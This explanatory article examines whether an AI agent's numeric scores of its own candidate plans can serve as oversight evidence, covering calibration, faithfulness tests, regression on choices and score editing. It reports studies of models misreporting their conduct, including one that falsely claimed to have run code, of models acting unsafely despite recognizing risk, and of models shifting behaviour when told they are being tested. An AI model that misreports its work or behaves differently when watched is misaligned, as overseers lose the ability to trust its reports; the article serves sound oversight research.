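# Can a model's numeric scores of its own plans serve as oversight evidence?

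## What are self-scores, and when would they count as evidence?

Developers now connect many large language models, which generate text, to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's files, so that the models can carry out tasks. A model used in this way is called an agent. Before it acts, an agent may be instructed to write down several possible courses of action, called candidate plans, score each one on criteria such as likely success, safety and cost, and then choose. A self-score is the number a model gives its own plan on one of these criteria. The scores go to the overseer, the person or system that decides whether to trust, check or block the choice. Their value as evidence depends on how the model produced them and how much they influenced its choice.

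### How the arrangement works

The model writes candidate plans, then scores each plan on every criterion. The model or surrounding code multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion should count, then adds up the results for each plan, and the plan with the highest total is chosen.

In an invented example, an agent has to move a shop's customer records to a new server. Plan A moves everything in one night. Plan B copies the records and runs both servers side by side for a week before the switch. Plan C moves only the active customers and leaves the rest in an archive. The model marks each plan out of ten on success, safety and cost-efficiency, which have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A high mark for cost-efficiency means the plan is cheap.

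| Plan | Success (0.5) | Safety (0.3) | Cost-efficiency (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.4 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 |

Plan B's total is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.4, slightly higher than A's. If B's safety score were one point lower, its total would fall to 7.1, below A's. If a tenth of the total weight moved from safety to success, A would win by 7.4 to 7.2. A model already disposed to choose A for some other reason could therefore put A first with one modest adjustment, and the table would look just as reasonable.

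It matters a good deal whether ordinary code or the model chooses the plan. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in which code chooses. A model typically writes two to four plans, each with a different strategy, a language model scores each plan from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the code selects the plan with the highest score. In other systems, the model writes the table of scores and then names its choice, and nothing guarantees that the choice depends on the scores. The model could write 7.4 next to B and then choose A, or choose B for reasons unrelated to the 7.4.

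If code always picks the plan with the highest total, this difficulty moves to the scoring step. The total determines the choice, but the plan's neat layout may have produced the 9 for safety. Srivastava and colleagues describe their scorer as "unbiased". Scoring each plan in a separate context does keep a mistake in one plan from affecting the scores of another, but the scorer can still misjudge an individual plan.

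A language model that grades text is called a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers turned to model judges largely because human grading is expensive, as Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer against set criteria. A self-score is a number that a model judge gives its own work. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), researchers have rarely tested what difference the design of the number scale makes.

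Models' self-ratings already help determine whether a human reviews an action. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a version of OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents, in which the model can rate the risk of each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown. A separate policy uses that rating to control whether the agent pauses to ask the user. This is only part of the full arrangement, since the model rates one action on one criterion and doesn't rate alternatives alongside it.

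### From search aid to evidence

The arrangement began as a way to get better answers, not to help an overseer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several next steps towards a solution, judge how promising each one was, and continue only from the best. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4 rated each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the program kept the best five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

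The method also allowed scores from 1 to 10. Yao and colleagues wrote that such scores "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making". That standard is sensible for a search, where a bad score wastes some effort, but it is low for evidence that a plan is safe.

In the same period, other researchers had models check their own finished plans, but the models passed too many bad ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) recounts that history and reports much better results from having the model go through a plan one action at a time, checking that each one's preconditions held. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle used as a standard planning test, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3%. So self-evaluation can work, at least where there are explicit rules to check against, but there are mostly no such rules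 for a score like "Safety: 9" on a server move.

### Three questions about one number

An overseer who looks at B's 9 for safety may want to know whether it is accurate, meaning that it matches the plan's real quality. The overseer may also want to know whether the table is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the choice, or whether the model would report something that counts against it. People easily confuse these questions because the same number seems relevant to all three.

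Researchers often ask a model to state the probability that it is right or will succeed, which they call verbalized confidence. They check the accuracy of these numbers in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the plans to which it gives a 70% chance should work. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate good plans from bad ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked good plan scores higher than a randomly picked bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

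A model that gave every plan a 70% chance of working, when 70% of them work, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not discriminate between plans that work and plans that fail. If it gave 95% to every plan that works and 90% to every plan that fails, its scores would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) cites earlier work showing that calibration and discrimination can vary independently in language models. Choosing among plans A, B and C requires discrimination, while deciding whether to run the chosen plan at all requires something like calibration. A bare "7 out of 10" can't be checked for calibration because it isn't stated as a probability.

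A driver is a feature of the options that changes which one the model chooses. A faithful table lists the drivers that affected the choice, even if the choice was terrible.

Suppose B deserves its 9 for safety, but the model chose B because the user had said they liked the idea of two servers, and it would have chosen B even with a 4. The table is then unfaithful even though the score is accurate. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a gap of roughly this kind. They collected 328 episodes in which agents in a simulated environment had done something risky. When they described the actions in the abstract, models called more than 98% of them risky. When they put the same models into the episodes just before the risky step, the models acted safely in 13.3% of cases on average.

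The 98% overstates how well the models recognize risk, since every case was risky and a model that always answered "risky" would have scored 100%. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and the basic test did not ask them to score their options before acting. Even so, it seems that a model can judge a risk correctly and not use that judgment when choosing what to do.

Now suppose code picks the plan with the highest total, but the 9 was an honest mistake because the copy leaves customer records exposed on the old server for a week. The table accurately shows why the plan was chosen, but the score behind the choice is wrong. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives a hint of how such mistakes can affect results. It tested a version of Tree of Thoughts on planning tasks that a program could check. The models scored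 partial plans from 0 to 10, and the two with the highest scores went forward. Compared with asking for a plan directly, this method lowered the success rate for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

None of those drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models were older ones without built-in reasoning. The piecemeal proposals may also have contributed to the drops as much as the scores did. But scores that reliably identified the better beginnings should have helped.

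A model can also make good choices while misreporting the preferences behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products on behalf of invented characters, each with hidden numerical preferences over five features. They then compared its reported weights (the importance it said each feature had) with its recovered weights (the importance they estimated from many of its choices). At one point in training, the recovered weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but only about 0.25 with the reported weights. Further training on choices alone raised the correlation between reported and recovered weights to 0.83. The decisions improved only modestly over that training, so an overseer who saw only their quality would have missed the large change in the reports.

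A table can also be accurate and faithful but omit what the overseer most needs to know. Suppose the user told the agent to consult the database administrator before drawing up any plans, and the agent didn't. B's three scores may all be right, and the agent may have chosen B because of them, but no column in the table shows that the agent skipped an instruction.

Models do not reliably report their own conduct when simply asked. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers asked a model follow-up questions about its conduct, which included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Its answers separated the bad transcripts from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.776. The researchers then added a second role to the same model, trained only to describe the model's conduct accurately, and that role reached 0.907. In one transcript, the model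 falsely claimed to have run code and maintained the claim when questioned, while the second role identified the falsehood.

Incentives seem to affect how honestly a model reports on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report after its answer, and training rewarded the report only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average, and nearly all the failures to admit it came from confusion. A self-score lacks this protection because it influences the choice of plan, and often its approval, so a low score can lead to the plan's rejection. An overseer also can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will report more honestly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*,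 found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* for the general rule behind these cases, that evidence for one property of a model's stated reasoning does not establish another. In one of their studies, a model looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to one step of its stated reasoning, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is some sign that the step affected the verdict. Yet a jury of three other models graded that reasoning less accurately than a rule that always answered "correct" (0.42 against 0.53), even though the jury had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer.

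Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. They studied written reasoning, but the labels also work well for scores. In the server case, if code picks the plan with the highest total, the link from totals to choice is supported. The link from B's actual safety to its score of 9 is assumed until someone checks it.

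### How much a tidy table proves

An observation is evidence for a claim to the extent that it occurs more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation provides no evidence for or against the claim.

A hypothetical example shows how little an overseer might learn from a tidy score table. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% estimate that an unstated driver, rather than the scores, decides the model's choice. Suppose also that the model produces a tidy table 90% of the time when the scores decide and 80% of the time when they don't, because a model told to fill in a table will nearly always do so. Out of 1,000 choices, an unstated driver decides 100, and 80 of those come with a tidy table. The scores decide the other 900, and 810 of those come with one. An unstated driver therefore decides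 80 of the 890 choices with tidy tables, or about 9%, so seeing the table lowers the overseer's estimate by only about one percentage point.

A test is stronger evidence than a tidy table if the model passes it 90% of the time when the scores decide its choice and 30% of the time when they do not. Such a test might check whether the choice stays the same when the plans are reordered. If the scores decide the choice in 900 of 1,000 cases, the model passes in 810 of those and in 30 of the other 100. After a pass, the probability that the scores do not decide is 30 out of 840, or about 3.6%. In terms of odds, the overseer starts at 1 to 9 that the scores do not decide. The tidy table multiplies those odds by 8/9, while a passed test multiplies them by 1/3. A failed test would change the probability much more, raising it to 70 out of 160, or about 44%.

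Collecting more tables of self-scores is a poor substitute for a passed test. Ten tables would provide about as much evidence as one passed test if they were independent, but the tendency that produced the first tidy table will also produce the next nine. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness), and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Neatness makes a table more plausible, and a model can easily produce neat tables.

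The ratio also depends on which question the overseer is asking. If the model gives a 9 for safety to 60% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones, then a 9 for B triples the odds that B is safe. The same score may barely change the odds that an unstated driver led the model to pick B.

An unfavourable self-score can be much stronger evidence than a favourable one. Suppose an agent rates half of its dangerous actions "high" risk and only 2% of its harmless ones. A "high" then multiplies the odds of danger by 25, while any other rating only roughly halves them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes a design in OpenHands that fits this asymmetry. OpenHands has fixed rules alongside the agent's self-rating, including one for catastrophic deletions, and can combine the verdicts by taking the most severe. The agent's "high" then counts even when nothing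 else has flagged the action, but its "low" cannot clear an action that the fixed rules have flagged.

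## How can an overseer find out what drove a choice?

A table of scores and the accompanying choice usually fit several explanations. The agent in the server example may pick plan A because it is likely to succeed, because it is cheap, or because it finishes overnight and the agent favours anything that finishes quickly. To separate these possibilities, an overseer has to change something and see whether the choice changes too. Researchers do this by fitting a statistical model to many choices, removing a feature of the options, editing a score, or training a model to have known preferences.

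### Fitting weights to many choices

The basic method, conjoint analysis, began in mathematical psychology and spread through market research (*From Prompts to Preferences*, 2026). Researchers describe each option by a few attributes and ask people to choose between options many times. They vary the attributes independently so that the choices show how much each attribute matters.

With two options, the usual tool is logistic regression. It treats each attribute as a push towards one option, in proportion to that option's lead on the attribute. The pushes add up to the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A:

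logit(p) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Here p is the probability of choosing A, each d is A's lead over B on one attribute (negative if A trails), and each β is a recovered weight. The constant β₀ captures any tendency to choose whichever plan is labeled A. The fitting procedure searches for the β values that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose an overseer gives the server agent several hundred such choices and estimates the coefficients below, with β₀ at zero. The agent's own table has no column for run time. A and B differ by the same amounts as before on the other three attributes.

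| Attribute | Coefficient | A's lead over B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Safety | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Cost-efficiency | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Short run time | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |

The logit is 1.2, so the agent chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. If the two plans took equally long, the logit would be 0.3 and the agent would choose A about 57% of the time. The largest driver is therefore something the table never mentions. The fit also exposes a second problem. The table gives safety more weight than cost-efficiency, but safety has the smallest coefficient of all, which is why A stays slightly ahead even with equal run times, although the table's totals put B first. (The coefficients are per point, so comparing them only makes sense if a point means roughly the same thing on each scale.)

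For three or more plans, the standard extension computes a weighted sum of each plan's attributes and makes the probability of choosing that plan proportional to the exponential of the sum. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used this extension to analyse language models' immigration decisions.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well such a regression predicts what models do. They gave models pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes marked low, medium or high. Every pair involved a trade-off. They also swapped the labels and changed the order of the attributes. After being fitted to 400 problems per theme, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally was about 11% less accurate. The models' choices therefore had a structure that the regression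 could partly capture.

### Why the model's own scores will not do

An overseer who regresses an agent's choices on its logged self-scores, instead of running the experiment, can misidentify what drove those choices. Suppose an agent always picks the faster plan, then gives that plan a 9 for success and its rival a 6. The success scores would predict every choice, so the overseer would conclude from the regression that success drove the choices, when run time had determined them. Adding run time to the regression would not help, because run time and the success scores would vary together.

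A model's written reasoning may justify a decision it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity that could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered that activity to push the decision the other way, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern for final answers. These experiments concern prose, but a model could also choose numeric scores to suit a decision. Models also show choice-supportive bias, which *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) defines as the tendency to credit a chosen option with good traits.

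If the experimenter sets each plan's attributes, the model can't adjust them after deciding. But it is then choosing among someone else's plans, and it may behave differently with its own.

### How recovered weights can mislead

The attributes of real plans rarely vary as independently as an experiment needs. Fast plans are often cheap, and if speed and cost always vary together, no regression can separate their effects. If the overseer also forgets to include run time, the coefficient on cost-efficiency will include run time's effect. Omitting a driver that varies independently of the others does less damage. The remaining coefficients keep roughly their relative sizes, and the omission shows up only as choices the regression can't predict.

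Even when an overseer varies the attributes of plans independently, the model may infer one attribute from another. For example, it may infer from "safety: high" that a plan is slow, and the safety coefficient will then include the effect of the inferred slowness. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes this problem in experiments where models simulate users, and *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) raised it earlier. Adding details to the prompt reduces these inferences, but the 2023 paper found that it also makes the simulated people overweight whatever the prompt mentions. An overseer who lists every plan's run time may therefore make run time matter more than it otherwise would.

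*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each attribute of a candidate affected a model's hiring scores. The study combined every level of every attribute to create 10,800 freelancer profiles, and matched each with 16 project briefs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then rated the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale for all 172,800 pairs. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and clearly mismatched skills lowered it by 0.7. Female and Arabic-sounding names changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points.

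That last result hid some interactions, where the weight of one attribute depends on another. For men with Arabic-sounding names, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller than for men with European names, while the penalty for having no track record was 0.068 points larger. These differences are small, but a regression without interaction terms would not have shown them. The model also penalized freelancers for charging either more or less than the client's rate. The researchers found this because they gave each rate its own coefficient. With a single straight-line coefficient, the two penalties would have partly cancelled out.

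The weights shifted when the model had to rank three candidates against each other. Skills became by far the strongest factor, experience and reputation counted for less, and names and education counted for more. (The paper prints the same prompt for ranking and scoring, so the exact ranking instruction is unclear.) Choosing among plans is closer to ranking than to scoring, so weights recovered from plans scored one at a time may not describe an agent's choices. The overseer could still use them to learn what affects the scores, such as which features of a plan earn it a 9 for safety.

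Freedman and Toni define the driver of a choice as the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option. Even a well-specified regression has errors in its coefficients, so if run time contributed 0.42 and success 0.40, a slight change in the fit could reverse their order. In that case, it makes more sense to say that both drove the choice.

### Removing or equalising one attribute

A more direct test is to remove one attribute and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni either deleted the attribute from both options or set it to "medium" for both. In the setting they examined most closely, removing an attribute changed more choices when the regression had ranked that attribute higher.

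In 314 cases, the model named one attribute as the most important and the regression picked out another. Deleting the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Equalising the attributes instead of deleting them gave 59.6% and 30.6%. Some of the changes were probably chance, since the models didn't always repeat a choice when nothing had changed, but chance doesn't explain the difference between the two attributes, so the regression had found something that mattered to these choices.

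The test can easily miss a feature that influenced the choice, though. In the server example, equalising run time lowers the probability of A from 77% to 57%. An agent that always gives its most likely answer would choose A both times, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that run time had made no difference. If the agent's answers vary, the overseer would need roughly 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The test also fails if either of two features would have been enough to produce the choice on its own, because removing just one leaves the choice unchanged.

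### Editing a score

The overseer can test the scores themselves, which neither of these methods does, by editing the table. Suppose the model wrote the original table and chose B. The overseer lowers B's safety score from 9 to 5, which reduces its total to 6.2, and has the model choose again from the edited table. If the choice depends on the scores, the model should now pick A.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran tests much like this one on twelve open models without built-in reasoning, across four tasks. In one task, the model marked a chemistry answer by filling in a weighted checklist and adding up the scores, which is much like totalling a score table. The researchers measured how often a model's decision matched its own checklist or other working, and how often it matched both before and after that working was edited. On three of the four tasks, the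 second rate was lower by 18 to 23 percentage points on average. The strongest models did better on the chemistry task, with gaps of 6 to 13 points. But on a task that involved tracing a computer program, the largest model's rate fell from 74% to 16%.

Much of this seems to have come from difficulty with the calculation. When the models only had to pass their working to a program that computed the decision, the gap usually shrank to under three points. This is a practical reason to let code add up the scores. Difficulty with the calculation doesn't explain everything, though, since the larger models in the program-tracing task apparently didn't use the edited trace and worked out the answer from the program itself. Firmer instructions to follow the edited version had little consistent effect. Training models on examples of following it worked better and raised one model's result on the chemistry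 task from 52% to 73%.

If the choice follows the edit, a written score can influence the choice. That doesn't show that the original 9 produced the original choice, or that B deserved it. If the choice doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the scores, made a mistake in the sum, or reacted to the edit as text it didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's ability to identify such text when asked from a tendency to drift back to its usual behaviour without comment. A model could therefore return to B and never mention the edit. Asking the model whether anyone had changed the table would also provide little evidence. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models noticed altered reasoning only at modest rates and answered yes too often when asked yes-or-no questions about tampering.

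### Training in known preferences

All of these methods infer what drove a choice, which nobody knows for certain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating the preferences themselves, much as Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later did in their product-choice study. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, whose randomly generated preference weights never appeared in the training data. The weights estimated from each model's 50 new choices per character correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

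In separate conversations, researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and the answers moderately matched the weights recovered from the models' choices. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and they could not infer them from their own choices, which were not in view. This is therefore the cleanest test of whether a model can report what drives its choices.

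It still doesn't show that the models introspected. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, training a model to have a preference may also have trained it to report that preference. The method also doesn't reveal preferences that nobody trained in, and the researchers had to go back to regression to find those. Their question listed all five attributes, which made the task much easier than if the model had to bring up an unlisted one. An overseer could make the test harder by training a model to prefer short run times, leaving run time out of the table, and seeing whether the model mentions it.

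### Weights that change with the prompt

Whichever method the overseer uses, the result applies only to the prompt that produced it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then repeated all the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

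The extra sentence lowered average willingness across the 12,800 judgments from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The probability of success was the largest factor in the ratings for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models when it was added.

The evidence that this reflects greater concern for civilians is weak. Scores bunched near zero under the test sentence, so Chupilkin rescaled them before comparing the weights. In the rescaled scores, the test sentence lowered the effect of likely success from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian victims rose only from 0.81 to 0.88, too little to rule out no change. Mostly, the models responded less to the reasons for going to war. The study doesn't show deception, and it tested only one sentence, which was unusually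 blunt.

Asking an agent to score its plans for safety hints at what the overseer is looking for, and the request may itself change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' risky choices closer to textbook economic rationality, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them back. So an overseer should recover the weights behind an agent's choices using the exact prompt the agent will work under, including the request for scores.

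### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

A single figure for how faithful the agent's reports are will depend heavily on how the overseer measures it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic classifiers on 10,276 cases in which a hint had moved a model to a wrong answer. Each classifier judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment was 74.4% by a search for set phrases, 82.6% by the same search backed by a panel of three models, and 69.7% by a single model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the rate was 97.3% by the panel method and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4. The phrase search looked for any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning treated it as a reason for the answer. One of the twelve models ranked first by the panel method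 and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to explanations that usually don't specify what they claim. For example, "the agent chose A because it runs fast" could mean that short run time was enough to favour A. This is true, because with the other three attributes equal, the logit is 0.9 and the agent picks A about 71% of the time. The statement could also mean that A would not have been the favourite without its short run time. This is false, because the agent would still pick A 57% of the time. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. An overseer who wants to know whether removing the preference for speed would reverse the decision needs the second test.

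*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour, and finds that the best explanations correct about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because small changes in wording that a person would ignore can change a model's answer. Both papers may be right, since an explanation that mentions only success and cost could improve predictions a good deal and still leave out run time.

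### A standard of evidence

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter rule for claims about self-explanation. Under this rule, researchers pair every favourable result with a control that resembles the real test as closely as possible but lacks the variable in question, and they count only the part of the effect that exceeds the control as evidence.

Eftekharizadeh demonstrated the proposal by adding a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert, and in the fourth 6.4% did. A model could still have used the expert's opinion in writing an explanation that didn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the models' internal activity. In one model, a pattern that encoded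 the opinion also seemed to affect the explanation, but a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The more common control, a random pattern, would not have exposed this problem.

The same rule applies to edited scores. Suppose lowering B's safety score by four points changes the choice in 40% of cases, while an equal cut in a column that doesn't count towards the total, such as the length of the plan's name, changes it in 25%. Only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence that the safety score mattered. Freedman and Toni ran a similar control by replacing one attribute of their drugs with an irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Their regression identified the irrelevant attribute as the driver in fewer than 2% of cases.

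Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a claim that fails its control is "not established" rather than false, because the influence may have taken a route that the test didn't cover. Passing doesn't prove a claim either. Another model passed on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, so the cause was unclear. The rule also requires researchers to fix their tests and thresholds before they see the final data, because anyone who keeps trying new tests will eventually get a favourable result.

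## Do the scores match the choice and what drove it?

Recovering an agent's weights takes hundreds of choices, so an overseer might start with two quicker checks. The first is to have the model score the same plans again and see whether the numbers repeat. The second is to see whether the model picks the plan it scored highest. If plan B gets a 9 for safety on one run and a 7 on the next, neither number can be a precise guide to the plan or to the model's reasons for choosing it.

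### How steady the numbers are

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts. Each model rated each answer ten times, at a setting that lets its output vary from run to run. For the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the model's most common rating for that answer, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

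Variation of this size would often reverse a close result. Suppose each score for plans A and B in the server example has a 75% chance of taking its usual value and is otherwise one point higher or lower, independently of the other scores. B usually leads 7.4 to 7.2, but A would overtake it in about 27% of runs and tie with it in another 9%. Averaging ten runs would cut A's chance of finishing ahead to about 7%. The overseer could also make the model always give its most probable number, which would stop the variation but hide how close another number came to being the most probable.

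Ratings also often tie. Each prompt in the study came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 preferred. Depending on the judge, the two answers tied 42% to 69% of the time on a five-point scale and 23% to 48% of the time on a ten-point scale. The ratings bunched near the top, and some strong judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

A finer scale helps only if the model can make finer distinctions. When Llama 3 70B moved from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale, the share of pairs it ordered the same way as GPT-4 rose by 11 percentage points, and the share it ordered the opposite way rose by 4. For InternLM2.5 20B, both shares rose by about 17 points, so it broke ties about as well as chance would. An overseer who asks for scores out of 100 to avoid ties may therefore get different numbers for plans that the model can't tell apart.

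### When the score and the choice conflict

A judge can also rate one answer higher and then prefer the other when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a conflict ratio. Each judge rated answers one at a time, from 1 to 5, then compared them in pairs. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs in which the higher-rated answer loses or ties the comparison, or in which two equally rated answers don't tie.

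| Judge | Conflict ratio, ratings from 1 to 5 | Conflict ratio, probability-weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

For the last column, the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If a model put 60% of its probability on 90 and 40% on 70, its rating would be 82. This lowered the conflict ratio by 5 to 8 percentage points, so part of the conflict came from limiting ratings to a few whole numbers.

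The conflict ratio overstates how often a judge prefers the answer it scored lower, because it also counts mismatches that involve ties. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed, so a judge that tended to favour the first answer would also produce conflicts. Reasoning training doesn't necessarily reduce conflicts. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, about twice that of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had weakened its ability to judge.

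*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) tested newer judges on six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to an agent comparing its own plans. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the study checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won a direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, it won 77.7% of the time in the easy set and 41.5% in the hard set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. The rates below 50% probably reflect many ties, since choosing at random between two answers with different scores would match the scores half the time.

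Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency in direct comparisons to judges changing their criteria from pair to pair. When they had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, its verdicts changed 16.1% less often when the answers swapped places. A plan table with fixed columns may have a similar effect.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such figures make judges look worse than they are. It starts from a standard model in which a judge prefers one text over another with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the difference in quality. If Δ is 0.2, the better text wins only 55% of the time, so reversals are normal and do little harm to a ranking. If Δ is 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a reversal is probably a mistake. On a set of school texts that teachers had ranked, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when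 the texts were swapped in 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the pairs furthest apart. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the judge's consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs.

This should reassure an overseer who only wants a good plan, since either will do if A and B are about equally good, but it is less reassuring to one who wants to know why the agent chose the plan it did. Plans with similar totals can also have quite different risks. In the server example, A's total is only 0.2 below B's, but its safety score is three points lower.

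Some conflicts between scores and choices may arise because the model rates each option alone. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models reported how they would feel about winning or losing money and also made choices about it. Most models exaggerated gains in their ratings but not in their choices. This distortion largely disappeared when each model could compare its own ratings, so the paper does not conclude that ratings and choices drew on separate values. Scoring each plan in a separate context, as the GRASP planner does, prevents that comparison.

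*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with decisions in disability assessments. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, read 20 fictional case descriptions, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. The ratings had no statistically significant relationship with the number of people the models judged to need care. The same was true of 35 physicians and psychologists.

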